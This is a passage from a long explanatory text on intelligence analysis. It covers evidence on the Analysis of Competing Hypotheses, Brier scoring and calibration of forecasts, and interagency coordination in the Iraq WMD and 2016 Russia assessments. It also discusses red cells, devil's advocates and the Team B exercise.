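All the analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man came from. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the local population. The analysts knew how common each of 12 characteristics, such as speaking a particular language, was in each tribe, and which of these characteristics the man had. If the characteristics are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that he was from the Conda, the tribe with 30% of the population, and a 31% chance that he was from the Dengo, the largest tribe.

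Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH chose the Conda tribe, as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. Random guessing would have produced about six in each group. Only three of the ACH group took the tribes' sizes into account, compared with 13 of the others.

The analysts also gave each of the four tribes a probability. These should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other group. The ACH group's probabilities were wrong by an average of 26 percentage points, against 21 for the other group. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that ACH made the analysts more accurate. It doesn't establish that ACH made them less accurate either, because with so few analysts, differences of this size could be due to chance.

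The ACH group was much better at judging which characteristics were useful. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with an objective measure of usefulness, against 0.17 for the others. But those who rated the characteristics well were hardly more accurate about the tribes than those who rated them badly. An analyst who knows which clue matters also needs to know how to combine it with the eleven others.

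Martha Whitesmith tested ACH in a different intelligence scenario and found that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people receive evidence. She noted that many published studies of these biases had fewer than 50 participants, but argued that such samples were not necessarily too small. In a later chapter, *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, she pooled earlier studies and found no compelling evidence that the biases work differently in intelligence than elsewhere. If they work the same way, agencies can learn from experiments on people outside intelligence. In one such experiment, *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues taught 191 law students about either ACH or biases in general, and had them choose six of 24 possible questions about a criminal case.

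In *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), Wilcox and Mandel reviewed six experiments and concluded that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve the quality of judgments and may reduce it, though parts of it might help. They advise agencies not to make ACH or training in it compulsory. Mandel had also worked on the British experiment, so the review is not entirely independent, but Whitesmith separately reached a similar result.

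There may also be less bias to correct than Heuer supposed. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* that the British experiment found little confirmation bias even among analysts without the training.

### What defenders of ACH can still say

Supporters of ACH can fairly object that the British analysts had hardly learned it. Only five of the 25 ranked the tribes by contrary evidence alone, as the method requires, and most added up the evidence on both sides. The experiment therefore tested ACH as people use it after a short course, which is the right test for an agency deciding whether to pay for the course, but not for judging an analyst who has practised the method for years. Dhami and colleagues reply that agencies don't follow the method strictly either. A British defence manual uses the name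 ACH for a different method, in which analysts score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores.

Another objection is that real questions don't come with exact percentages. The researchers answer that a method that doesn't help with a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. But the tidy problem left out what may be the method's most useful step, coming up with the hypotheses, because the analysts received all four in advance. The trouble in 2002 was that few American analysts seriously considered that Iraq might have no weapons of mass destruction.

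Heuer's own example was India's 1998 nuclear tests, which surprised US agencies that had reported no sign of them. He argued that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) would have required analysts to ask whether they would see any signs if India was hiding its preparations. This is plausible, although he already knew the outcome when he argued it.

For a reviewer, the most important argument for ACH is that it leaves an audit trail, so two people who disagree can find the exact cell of the matrix where they differ. But in the British study, nine of the 25 ACH analysts reached conclusions that did not match their own matrices, and only one applied the marks consistently. Among the untrained analysts, all 16 whose reasoning the researchers could trace reached conclusions that followed from it. A reviewer who approved one of those nine matrices would have approved reasoning the analyst had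 not relied on, though one who spotted the mismatch would have known to ask about it. Heuer similarly told analysts that if they disagreed with the matrix, they must have left something out and should go back and add it.

### The Brier score

Another way to judge analysts is to record their forecasts and see what happens. The usual measure is the Brier score. For each forecast, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the stated probability and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. Here are four invented forecasts:

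| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norland attacks Vesk by 30 June | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| The finance minister resigns | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Two neighbours sign a border treaty | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| The election takes place on time | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |

The squares add up to 0.50, and dividing by four gives a score of 0.125. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25, and someone who was always certain and always wrong would score 1.

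Analysts can't expect to improve this score by exaggerating or hedging. An analyst who truly believes that an event has a 70% chance, and says so, expects a squared error of

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

Claiming certainty would raise the expected error to 0.30, and reporting 50% would raise it to 0.25. Analysts who know their estimates are scored therefore have a reason to report what they actually think.

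### Calibration and the Canadian record

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an analyst is well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance will occur. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Good forecasters also give higher probabilities on the days when it rains, an ability called discrimination.

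*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) measured both for 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit, covering almost seven years to December 2011. Mandel recalled in Policy Options that the study was possible because the unit's analysts had attached numbers to their forecasts and Alan Barnes had begun tracking the outcomes. The reports sent to readers did not include the numbers.

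The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.074, and 94% of them were on the right side of 50%. The score breaks down as

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074.

The unit would have scored 0.240 by giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened. Its ability to distinguish events that would happen from those that would not (discrimination) lowered that score by 0.182, and imperfect calibration added 0.016. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events to which they gave a high probability happened more often than they predicted, and those to which they gave a low probability happened less often. They were most cautious on difficult questions and those that mattered most to policy.

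Mandel and Barnes then tried correcting the forecasts by moving them away from 50%. For a stated probability *f*, their formula was

*f*^2.2 ÷ (*f*^2.2 + (1 − *f*)^2.2),

which turns 75% into about 92%. A simplified version that used only the unit's own scale cut the typical gap between stated and observed frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. But the researchers chose the correction using the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably do less well on new ones. The simplified version also turned 90% into certainty. A manager might use it to tell analysts that they are too timid, but should not use it to tell a minister that something is sure to happen.

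The record is impressive, though some of the questions were easy. For example, the analysts judged it very unlikely that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months, which is true of most pairs of countries. Experts in Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasting did much worse, but some of their questions looked up to five years ahead. About a fifth of the Canadian numerical forecasts were left out because their outcomes were too ambiguous. Counting these as partly right or unknown raised the score only to 0.090.

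In a larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) again found that the forecasts were very well calibrated but underconfident. This time they could score only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts. Most other agencies don't track the accuracy of their forecasts, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021).

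### Tournaments and prediction markets

In a 2011 report, the US National Academy of Sciences urged the intelligence agencies to keep such records. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers et al., 2015) recounts that the agencies' research arm, IARPA, responded by sponsoring a forecasting tournament. From 2011 to 2015, five university groups competed for the best Brier scores on hundreds of questions, such as whether North Korea would launch a multi-stage missile before 10 May 2014. One group, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers from around the world.

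Unlike the research on ACH, the tournament produced a short course that made people more accurate. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour's training in probability and common biases improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with a control group, in each of four years. This gain is modest, since it would lower a score of 0.200 to between 0.178 and 0.188, but the training takes little time. Practice also improved accuracy.

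The agencies also ran a classified prediction market, in which employees traded contracts that paid out if an event happened. The price of a contract serves as a shared estimate of the event's probability. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and posed the same questions to the market. The market's forecasts were substantially more accurate than those in the reports.

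The comparison may have been unfair to the reports, which expressed their forecasts in words. The researchers asked experienced analysts to read the reports and supply the numbers, so some of the error may have come from these analysts misreading the forecasts, as Kent's colleagues misread one another. In a reply, Mandel (2019) argued that people should be sceptical both of the market's advantage and of the claim that it came from the wisdom of the crowd, although he favours combining forecasts.

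Public prediction markets now have long records too. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) covers 1,141 questions that the company Hypermind's markets settled between 2014 and July 2026. Prices differed from the observed frequencies by less than one percentage point on average, and the Brier score was 45.6% better than chance. These are the company's figures about its own product. The markets were almost perfectly calibrated but still had more than half the error that chance would produce, which shows that calibration can be much better than discrimination.

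### What averaging adds

An agency can improve its estimates without a prediction market by averaging the forecasts of several analysts. If one analyst gives an event a 60% chance, another gives it 90%, and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The average forecast, 75%, has a squared error of 0.0625. The squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the average of the analysts' squared errors, though the best analyst may have a smaller one.

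The 50 British analysts' estimates about the tribes were off by an average of 23 percentage points. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100% cut this error to 15 points, and averaging everyone's adjusted answers cut it to 9. Averaging the answers of just three analysts gave much of the benefit.

These figures overstate the analysts' skill. Averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, because it pulls all four probabilities towards 25%, and someone who gave every tribe 25% would have been wrong by only 13.5 points. Using the tribes' shares of the population alone would have given an error of 9.5 points, almost as good as the average of all 50 analysts' estimates, although it would have ranked the wrong tribe first. But averaging the estimates of more analysts also ranked the tribes more accurately, while averaging more random numbers did not, so the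 analysts' estimates evidently contained some real information that averaging helped to bring out.

For averaging to work, analysts should write down their estimates before they see anyone else's. Even then, averaging can't remove an error they all share, and it can make a forecast too cautious. If five analysts each hold a different piece of evidence and each say 70%, the average is 70%, even if the five pieces together would justify 90%.

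### What a score can't measure

Many judgments in intelligence reports don't predict anything a scorer could later check. "Relations will remain tense" will seem true to almost anyone, and an explanation of why a leader acted may never be confirmed or refuted. An agency that judged its analysts only by their scores would encourage them to write about whatever is easy to score.

Some analysts object to scoring altogether, and MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government, recorded several of their arguments. One was that when a forecast event doesn't happen, nobody can tell whether the forecast was accurate. This is true of a single forecast, but much less so of several hundred. Another was that an early warning is worth more than an accurate one that comes too late to act on. This is harder to answer, because if a minister prevents an attack after reading that it is likely,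 the warning counts as an error.

Average scores also barely reflect rare mistakes, even those a minister would consider disastrous. If the Canadian unit had made one more forecast, giving a 1% chance to a war that then broke out, the squared error of about 0.98 would have raised its average over some 1,500 forecasts by only about 0.0006.

A long record doesn't solve this. Suppose analysts give each of 100 unrelated wars a 1% chance when the true chance is 3%. The probability that at most one of the wars breaks out is

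0.97^100 + 100 × 0.03 × 0.97^99 ≈ 0.19.

Analysts who understated the danger threefold would still look well calibrated, or even too pessimistic, about one time in five. A reviewer therefore has to examine the evidence and assumptions behind each judgment of this kind.

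## Settling disagreements between agencies before they reach the top

Averaging two agencies' probabilities discards the reasons behind them. A president deciding whether to go to war may need to know that one agency thinks a metal tube is for making bombs, that another thinks it is for a rocket, and which agency employs the relevant experts. US agencies work through such disagreements in a step called coordination, and its most formal version produces a National Intelligence Estimate.

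### How agencies agree on an estimate

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes how an intelligence estimate is produced. Officials, members of Congress or military commanders can ask for one. The National Intelligence Council then prepares terms of reference, an outline of the questions to answer. One of the council's officers oversees the work, though the drafter may come from an agency or from outside government.

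Specialists in each agency comment on the draft, then meet to go through it line by line. Anyone who objects tries to persuade the others and, if that fails, can write a dissent, which appears in a footnote or a text box. The council normally also asks outside experts for their views and includes a summary. Finally, the heads of the agencies meet and usually approve the estimate the same day.

Sherman Kent, who ran the estimates board for 15 years, wrote that an estimate belonged to the director of central intelligence. The other agency heads were free to dissent but could not outvote the director. The director of national intelligence now has this role.

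The council's officers told the committee that they would like about three months for an estimate, but they can work much faster. When Moscow threatened Britain and France during the Suez crisis of 1956, the agencies produced a draft in about 30 minutes and cleared it within hours.

### One text or several

An agreed text saves the decision-maker from settling a technical argument and makes specialists defend their views to people with different evidence. But the specialists may settle on wording vague enough to suit everyone, as Kent's colleagues did over Yugoslavia. Separate assessments show how much the agencies disagree, and one agency's mistake is less likely to spread to the others. But a reader can pick the most convenient assessment, and the agency that wrote it may never have to answer objections.

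In the summer of 2002, staff in the Pentagon's policy office thought the CIA was underrating Iraq's links to al Qaeda, and they briefed the defence secretary on their own competing assessment of the intelligence. The deputy secretary then suggested that they debate it with the CIA. He wrote that the goal was "not to produce a consensus product, but rather to scrub one another's arguments".

The two sides met, and the participants interviewed by the Senate committee described a frank exchange. But when the intelligence analysts asked one of the Pentagon staff to put her disagreements in footnotes, she refused, because the paper was not a National Intelligence Estimate and she was working for a policy office. The Pentagon staff had left out a slide criticising the agencies' methods when they briefed George Tenet, the CIA director, but they included it in September when they briefed the deputy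 national security adviser and the vice-president's chief of staff.

That briefing included an alleged meeting in Prague between a 9/11 hijacker and an Iraqi intelligence officer, which the CIA thought had probably never happened. The committee later found the CIA's assessments of Iraq's links to al Qaeda reasonable. Competition would have been more useful to the White House if each side's answers to the other had appeared on the same page. An agreed text with signed dissents can present both, but it helps only if people read the dissents.

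### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of high-strength aluminium alloy. On 10 April the CIA told senior readers that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it in a thin-walled cylinder called a rotor, and the alloy was strong enough to make one.

The Energy Department, which has the government's main nuclear experts, published its objection the next day. The tubes were half as wide as the centrifuge Iraq had tested in 1990, and Iraq did not seem to be buying the other parts it would need. By 9 May the department had found a better explanation. Iraq had used similar tubes for 81-millimetre rockets and had owned 160,000 of them in 1989.

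CIA analysts replied that the tubes matched a 1950s centrifuge by the engineer Gernot Zippe. The measurements that the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence collected show how good the match was:

| | Tubes Iraq wanted in 2001 | Rocket tubes Iraq declared in 1996 | Zippe's closest design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 900 mm | 900 mm | 332 mm |
| Inside diameter | 74.4 mm | 74.4 mm | 74.2 mm |
| Outside diameter | 81 mm | 81 mm | 76.2 mm |
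| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | 1 mm |

The CIA's chart left out the rocket tubes and gave the wall thickness of Zippe's centrifuge as 2.8 mm. Energy Department analysts asked Zippe, who said the walls had never been thicker than 1 mm.

The quantity was also odd for a centrifuge programme. Even if Iraq could make 20 good centrifuges a day, making 60,000 would take 3,000 working days, or about 12 years. The CIA answered that Iraq habitually bought more than it needed so that it would have enough good pieces.

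The CIA's best argument was that Iraq wanted the tubes made more precisely than a rocket required. American rocket designers agreed that the specifications were excessive, but told the committee that inexperienced engineers often ask for more precision than they need. In early 2003 UN nuclear inspectors traced the specifications to an Iraqi engineer who had to improve the rocket without significantly changing its design. The CIA rejected the inspectors' conclusion that the tubes were for rockets.

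The National Ground Intelligence Center, which specialises in conventional ground weapons, also supported the CIA and thought the tubes unsuitable for rockets. But the Center's analyst had not read the Energy Department's papers and did not know the specifications of the Medusa, an Italian rocket with tubes of the same alloy and dimensions.

The agencies had been producing competing assessments for well over a year, but not on equal terms. Between July 2001 and July 2002 the CIA wrote at least nine more papers on the tubes, most of which went only to senior policymakers and not to analysts elsewhere. Tenet, who briefed the president six days a week, told the committee that he had not known about the dispute until September 2002.

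In September 2002, senators facing a vote on war with Iraq asked for an intelligence estimate. The National Intelligence Council sent out a draft on 23 September and held an all-day meeting on the 25th, and the agency heads approved the estimate on 1 October. The council did not consult outside experts. Its vice-chairman later said they would have been "an amen chorus", but on Iraq's aluminium tubes, at least, the council could have found plenty of dissenters among scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories.

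At the meeting, Energy Department analysts asked which centrifuge design Iraq planned to use. The CIA's centrifuge analyst replied that the Iraqis were "tricky" and that nobody could say. The CIA's view still became the main text, while Energy and the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) put their dissents in text boxes. Energy did agree, for other reasons, that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme. INR thought the evidence was too weak for that conclusion too, and the committee later sided with INR.

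The estimate attributed the majority view to "most agencies", which were the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and two agencies that mainly collect intelligence and do not produce all-source analysis. The agencies that do produce all-source analysis were split two against two. DIA analysts had also found the CIA's presentation "very compelling", so their vote was not entirely independent.

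After the estimate appeared, the CIA reported that one of the tubes had spun at centrifuge speed for two hours. A corrected report in May 2003, after the invasion, showed that in 31 tests only one tube had run at that speed without visible damage, and it had run for 65 minutes. When asked why the Energy Department had not taken part, the CIA analyst said, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

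### What happened to the caveats

An annex to the estimate set out each side's case on the tubes at length. The key judgments reduced the Energy Department's objection to a sentence in brackets, but a reader could still see who disagreed. But the statement near their start that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" was firmer than the underlying text. CIA analysts told the committee they would have preferred to begin it with "we judge" or "we assess". An INR analyst said the agencies had failed to coordinate the key judgments properly.

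According to National Journal (2006), President Bush's one-page summary still included the dissent from the Energy Department and INR, which both thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. Mother Jones points out that he cited the tubes anyway as evidence of a nuclear programme in his State of the Union address three months later. In this case coordination did bring the disagreement to the president, and his use of the tubes as evidence was a separate problem.

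The public got less detail about the disagreement. On 4 October 2002 the CIA published a paper on Iraq's weapons, with key judgments adapted from the estimate's. It said that "most intelligence specialists" thought the tubes were for centrifuges and that "some" disagreed, but it did not reveal that the Energy Department was among those who disagreed. The officials responsible told the committee that naming an agency that believed the rocket explanation could have helped Iraq use it as a cover story. That concern is reasonable in general, but The New York Times had reported the agencies' dispute three weeks before the paper came out.

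The public paper also dropped "we judge" and "we assess" from statements about chemical and biological weapons, so opinions read as facts. The official in charge said this was a matter of style, because nobody had decided whether the paper would name an author and readers would not know who "we" were. A similar paper from 1998 had expressed doubt with words such as "apparently" and "probably", which do not need a "we". The official's explanation also does not account for the removal of an admission that the agencies had "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical stockpile.

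Several analysts blamed the rush for mistakes in the estimate's wording. The committee accepted that more time might have fixed minor inaccuracies but did not think haste had caused the fundamental flaws. The history of the tubes supports the committee's view, because the CIA and the Energy Department had had 17 months to compare their evidence. Another three months would have helped only if the CIA had been willing to let others test its case.

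### The 2016 election assessment

The agencies had a similarly short deadline in December 2016, when President Obama asked for a joint assessment of Russian interference in that year's election. They finished it in 24 days. The assessment concluded that Vladimir Putin wanted to undermine faith in American democracy and damage Hillary Clinton, and that he "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. In May 2025 Trump's CIA director, John Ratcliffe, ordered a review of how the agencies had reached these judgments, particularly the last one.

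The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) found that the main authors had to write their draft in under a week and had under two days for formal coordination with other agencies. Most participants first saw the draft at or just before the only meeting, on 19 December. Staff then carried paper copies between buildings during a holiday week. The reviewers thought this led people to correct the wording instead of improving the argument.

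Secrecy made this worse. The judgment that Putin aspired to help Trump depended mainly on one CIA report, collected in July. The agency's director, John Brennan, had tightly restricted access to it, and most of the people who had to agree to the judgment first saw the report at the meeting. More than 200 officials later received the most secret version of the assessment, so the restrictions had kept out potential critics without limiting the finished assessment to a small group.

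The reviewers were also troubled by how closely the agency heads were involved. Brennan arranged for the CIA to write the draft and for only the CIA, FBI, NSA and ODNI to coordinate it, which left out the DIA and INR. The National Intelligence Council saw the final draft only hours before publication. One working day before the meeting, Brennan told CIA staff that he and two other agency heads had reached a "strong consensus" on Russia's intentions. The drafters said they had felt no pressure to reach particular conclusions, but the message may have discouraged disagreement.

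FBI leaders then insisted on including the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump and Russia compiled by a former British intelligence officer. The CIA's two senior managers for Russia objected. The agency heads put a summary of the dossier in an annex, with a disclaimer that it had not contributed to the conclusions. But the main text cited the annex among the points supporting the "aspired" judgment, which undercut the disclaimer.

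Even this hurried coordination did some good. The first draft put all three of Putin's goals in one finding. At the meeting, the NSA and a few other participants refused to give the third goal high confidence, because it had too few sources and another explanation was possible. It became a separate judgment, in which the CIA and FBI had high confidence and the NSA moderate confidence. The 2025 reviewers thought moderate confidence fitted the standards better. They also found that the assessment left out credible reports suggesting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won.

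Even so, the CIA reviewers called the assessment as a whole "defensible" and much of its tradecraft robust. They did not dispute the quality of the secret report behind the "aspired" judgment, and thought the assessment's authors had probably read the report's ambiguous wording correctly. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the reviewers found no reason to retract the judgment.

When Ratcliffe presented the review on X, he wrote that Obama-era officials had "manipulated intelligence and silenced career professionals". According to The Japan Times, he didn't mention that the review had backed the original conclusion. DiResta (2025), in *Retconning ‘Russiagate’*, accused him of encouraging the rewriting of history. Stars and Stripes (2025) described the review as his latest challenge to how officials had handled the Russia investigation.

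House Intelligence Committee Democrats argued that the dossier played no part in the assessment's conclusions. The dates support them, since its drafters first learned of the dossier on 20 December, the day after the meeting on a draft that already contained the "aspired" judgment. But the reviewers' objection still holds, because a reader who saw the dossier cited beneath that judgment would have taken it for evidence.

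The reviewers' suggestion that the deadline might have had a political motive is weaker. They saw no practical need to finish before Obama left office, but he may have asked for the answer by then simply because he wanted to read it. No other agency coordinated the review, although coordination was the step it examined, so the FBI, whose leaders it criticised, could not reply in a footnote.

### Signs that coordination has failed

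A reader who was not at the meeting can still look for signs of trouble:

- A dissent is far from the claim it disputes. INR called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but a late change of layout moved this comment to the annex on the tubes, about 60 pages from the passage on uranium. INR's own analysts didn't notice.
- The specialists are in the minority. The Air Force, which had the main technical expertise on drones, thought Iraq's small new drone was primarily for reconnaissance. The estimate said it was probably meant to deliver biological weapons and put the Air Force's view in a footnote, which the public paper left out.
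- The summary is more alarming than the text. The public paper added "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" to a key judgment on biological weapons. The estimate had discussed such attacks separately, as something Iraq might attempt if it feared for the regime's survival or wanted revenge.
- The paper cites people who weren't there to answer questions. The National Ground Intelligence Center did not attend the 2002 meeting, although the estimate relied on its analysis of rockets. The DIA represented it.
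- A correction stays inside one agency. In June 2003 the CIA told its director that it no longer had enough evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad. It did not send the memo to other agencies, and a year later none of them had published a correction.
- Nobody dissents on a difficult question. The estimate's section on biological weapons drew no significant objections, although much of it rested on Curveball. Most of the biological weapons analysts outside the CIA had not heard the doubts about him, so they had no reason to ask for a footnote.

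## Red cells and devil's advocates

When nobody objects to a judgment, its readers can't tell whether it is sound or everyone has made the same mistake. One remedy is to order somebody to object. The Catholic Church began doing this in the late sixteenth century, when Pope Sixtus V created the post of devil's advocate to collect every argument against a proposed saint.

In intelligence work, a devil's advocate attacks one judgment, whether or not he or she thinks it is wrong. Some red cells write alternative assessments, which explore possibilities that the main papers leave out. Others play the adversary and look for ways to defeat a plan. A decision-maker can also give a second team the same evidence as the first and see whether it reaches the same answer. Agencies vary, but the usual arrangements are these:

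| | Who appoints it | What it may see | To whom it reports | When it comes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | The agency head or the official managing the estimate | The draft and the evidence behind it | The authors and whoever approves the estimate | During drafting or just before approval |
| Red cell writing alternatives | The agency head | Whatever its members have clearance to read | Senior readers | At any time, often on subjects it chooses |
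| Red cell playing the adversary | The commander or the director of an exercise | What the enemy could know | The commander and the planners | Before the commander approves the plan |
| Second team | The decision-maker or an outside board | The same evidence as the first team | The person who asked for both answers | When a question justifies doing the work twice |

A second team requires the most resources, so leaders save it for important questions, such as whether Osama bin Laden was living in a particular house in Pakistan. A red cell can be much smaller. After a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the US Air Force's inspector general proposed using a red cell to question strikes.

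Anyone playing the adversary must be allowed to win. In 2002 a retired Marine general, Paul Van Riper, commanded the enemy side in a large American war game called Millennium Challenge and sank much of the US fleet with a surprise missile attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next, and he gave up his command in protest. The organisers had a practical reason to continue, since thousands of troops were waiting to practise the rest of the exercise. But someone who read only the final result would have thought the American plan had worked.

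### After the 1973 war

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel and surprised Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate. Aman believed that Egypt would not attack until it had enough air power to support an invasion of Sinai, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis call this belief "the concept". *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) reports that the Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, concluded that Aman had received ample warning but ignored it because it contradicted the concept. Analysts had not imagined that Egypt's president might start a war to force Israel to negotiate, without expecting to win it.

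Zamir, writing for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, recounts that the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, had a different assessment from Aman's but no place in the defence minister's main forum for such questions. Aman's view was practically the only one the leadership heard.

After the commission's inquiry, Aman set up a small unit to challenge the agency's assessments. The unit is called Ipcha Mistabra, a Talmudic phrase that means roughly "the opposite seems right". The unit is part of Aman but can send its papers to decision-makers outside the agency.

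US agencies had misjudged the same war, telling their readers two days before it began that major hostilities remained unlikely. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wanted "an automatic challenge" to any consensus, and his staff spent more than a year trying to design one. Most of the managers they consulted opposed a permanent devil's advocate, according to *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023), a historical study of the attempt. Some argued that role-players drift towards extreme positions because everyone knows they are acting. Another asked what policymakers should do with a counter-argument that the agencies didn't believe.

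Richard Shryock, whose office had examined the October failure, thought a challenger should mainly help analysts notice what they had overlooked, not give readers a second opinion. He wanted someone who did not share the analysts' preconceptions or read all the current reporting.

In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson, one of Colby's deputies, proposed a compromise. A senior officer would argue the opposing case throughout the drafting of an estimate, but normally only if the subject was unusually important, the judgments were clearly controversial or a mistake would do serious harm. When a mistake could be very damaging, the advocate and the estimate's manager would also report to the director in writing. Marchio found no record that Colby decided on the proposal.

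The CIA created its Red Cell after another surprise, the 9/11 attacks. Clement writes in *The Early Years of Intel Integration* that George Tenet, then the director, ordered it the day after the attacks, while Marchio dates the order to two days after. Tenet wanted the group to make senior officials "feel uncomfortable", according to an account reproduced on the blog Isegoria. It started with terrorism and later covered most regions and subjects. The cell writes to provoke thought and does not claim to give the agency's considered view. This frees its analysts to explore unlikely ideas, but it also makes their papers easy to ignore, even for readers who enjoy them.

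### The dispute over Team B

The best-known American second team came from outside the agencies. In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the forerunner of the board that selected the 19 CIA papers in 2026, asked for a competing analysis of Soviet strategic weapons. CIA director William Colby put off the request, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to it in 1976.

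In the exercise, three pairs of teams studied Soviet air defences, the accuracy of Soviet missiles and Soviet strategic objectives. Each Team A consisted of analysts already working on the official estimate. Bush and a committee of the board chose the members of each Team B. A CIA memo lists the agreed steps. The teams met to criticise each other's first drafts, revised them, and presented their views to the heads of the agencies. Team B then commented in writing on Team A's estimate, and Team A prepared comments on Team B's report.

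The teams studying air defences and missile accuracy worked together constructively and attracted little attention. The Team B on Soviet objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, wrote what Marchio calls a "lengthy polemic" against the agencies' analysts. Someone leaked it, and opponents of better relations with Moscow used it in their campaign.

Defenders of Team B can point out that in the 1960s US estimates had repeatedly understated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, reprinted parts of Pipes's report in its *From the Archives* (2025). The introduction to the reprint criticises rivalry between agencies and the habit of studying each Soviet weapons programme in isolation, and argues that some of the old faults still affect American assessments.

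Critics point to Team B's errors. It suggested that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning advocacy group, puts the number deployed at 235. Team B also found no evidence that the Soviet Union could detect American submarines without using sound, but suggested that it might already have deployed a system that did so. CIA analysts later reasoned the same way when they explained away the wall in Curveball's story. A 1989 CIA review found that the agency had "substantially overestimated" the Soviet threat in every year from 1974 to 1986. Team B may have influenced the later estimates, but those of 1974 and 1975 were already too high when it called for more alarm.

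In a 2004 Los Angeles Times opinion piece, *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*, Lawrence Korb blamed the whole concept on hard-liners unwilling to accept the judgments of intelligence professionals. That goes too far, since two of the three exercises worked. According to the Center for American Progress, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's 1978 report, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, faulted the mix of political views on Team B. Senators Gary Hart, Daniel Patrick Moynihan and Malcolm Wallop each added separate views to the report.

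Asking about Soviet objectives probably did as much damage as the choice of members. The accuracy of a missile is a secret, and new evidence can narrow a disagreement about it. Soviet objectives were closer to a mystery, so people who had long distrusted Moscow could keep their answer whatever the evidence. A third team of people who thought the agencies exaggerated the threat would at least have shown readers how much the answer depended on who was asked.

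### Experiments on assigned and sincere dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested the complaint that role-playing is artificial. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant discussed with three others how much compensation to award in a case. The participant favoured a low award and saw on the first ballot that at least two of the others agreed. In some groups the third agreed too, while in others the third argued for a high award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The experimenters scripted the others' arguments and kept them identical whether the dissent was sincere or assigned. Participants who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view, whereas those who faced sincere dissent considered other possibilities.

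That experiment left participants unsure what the devil's advocate really believed. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) therefore compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate. One was known to believe the assigned position, one was known to disagree with it, and one had an unknown view. This time the measure was the number and quality of the solutions people proposed, and sincere dissent did better than all three, even the advocate who agreed with the assigned position. Nemeth explained in a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

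Other research has found benefits from assigned dissent. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision* reports that earlier studies also favoured dialectical inquiry, in which people debate two opposing plans, over taking an expert's advice alone. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, an experiment with 25 groups, found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, but that the groups took longer to finish their plans.

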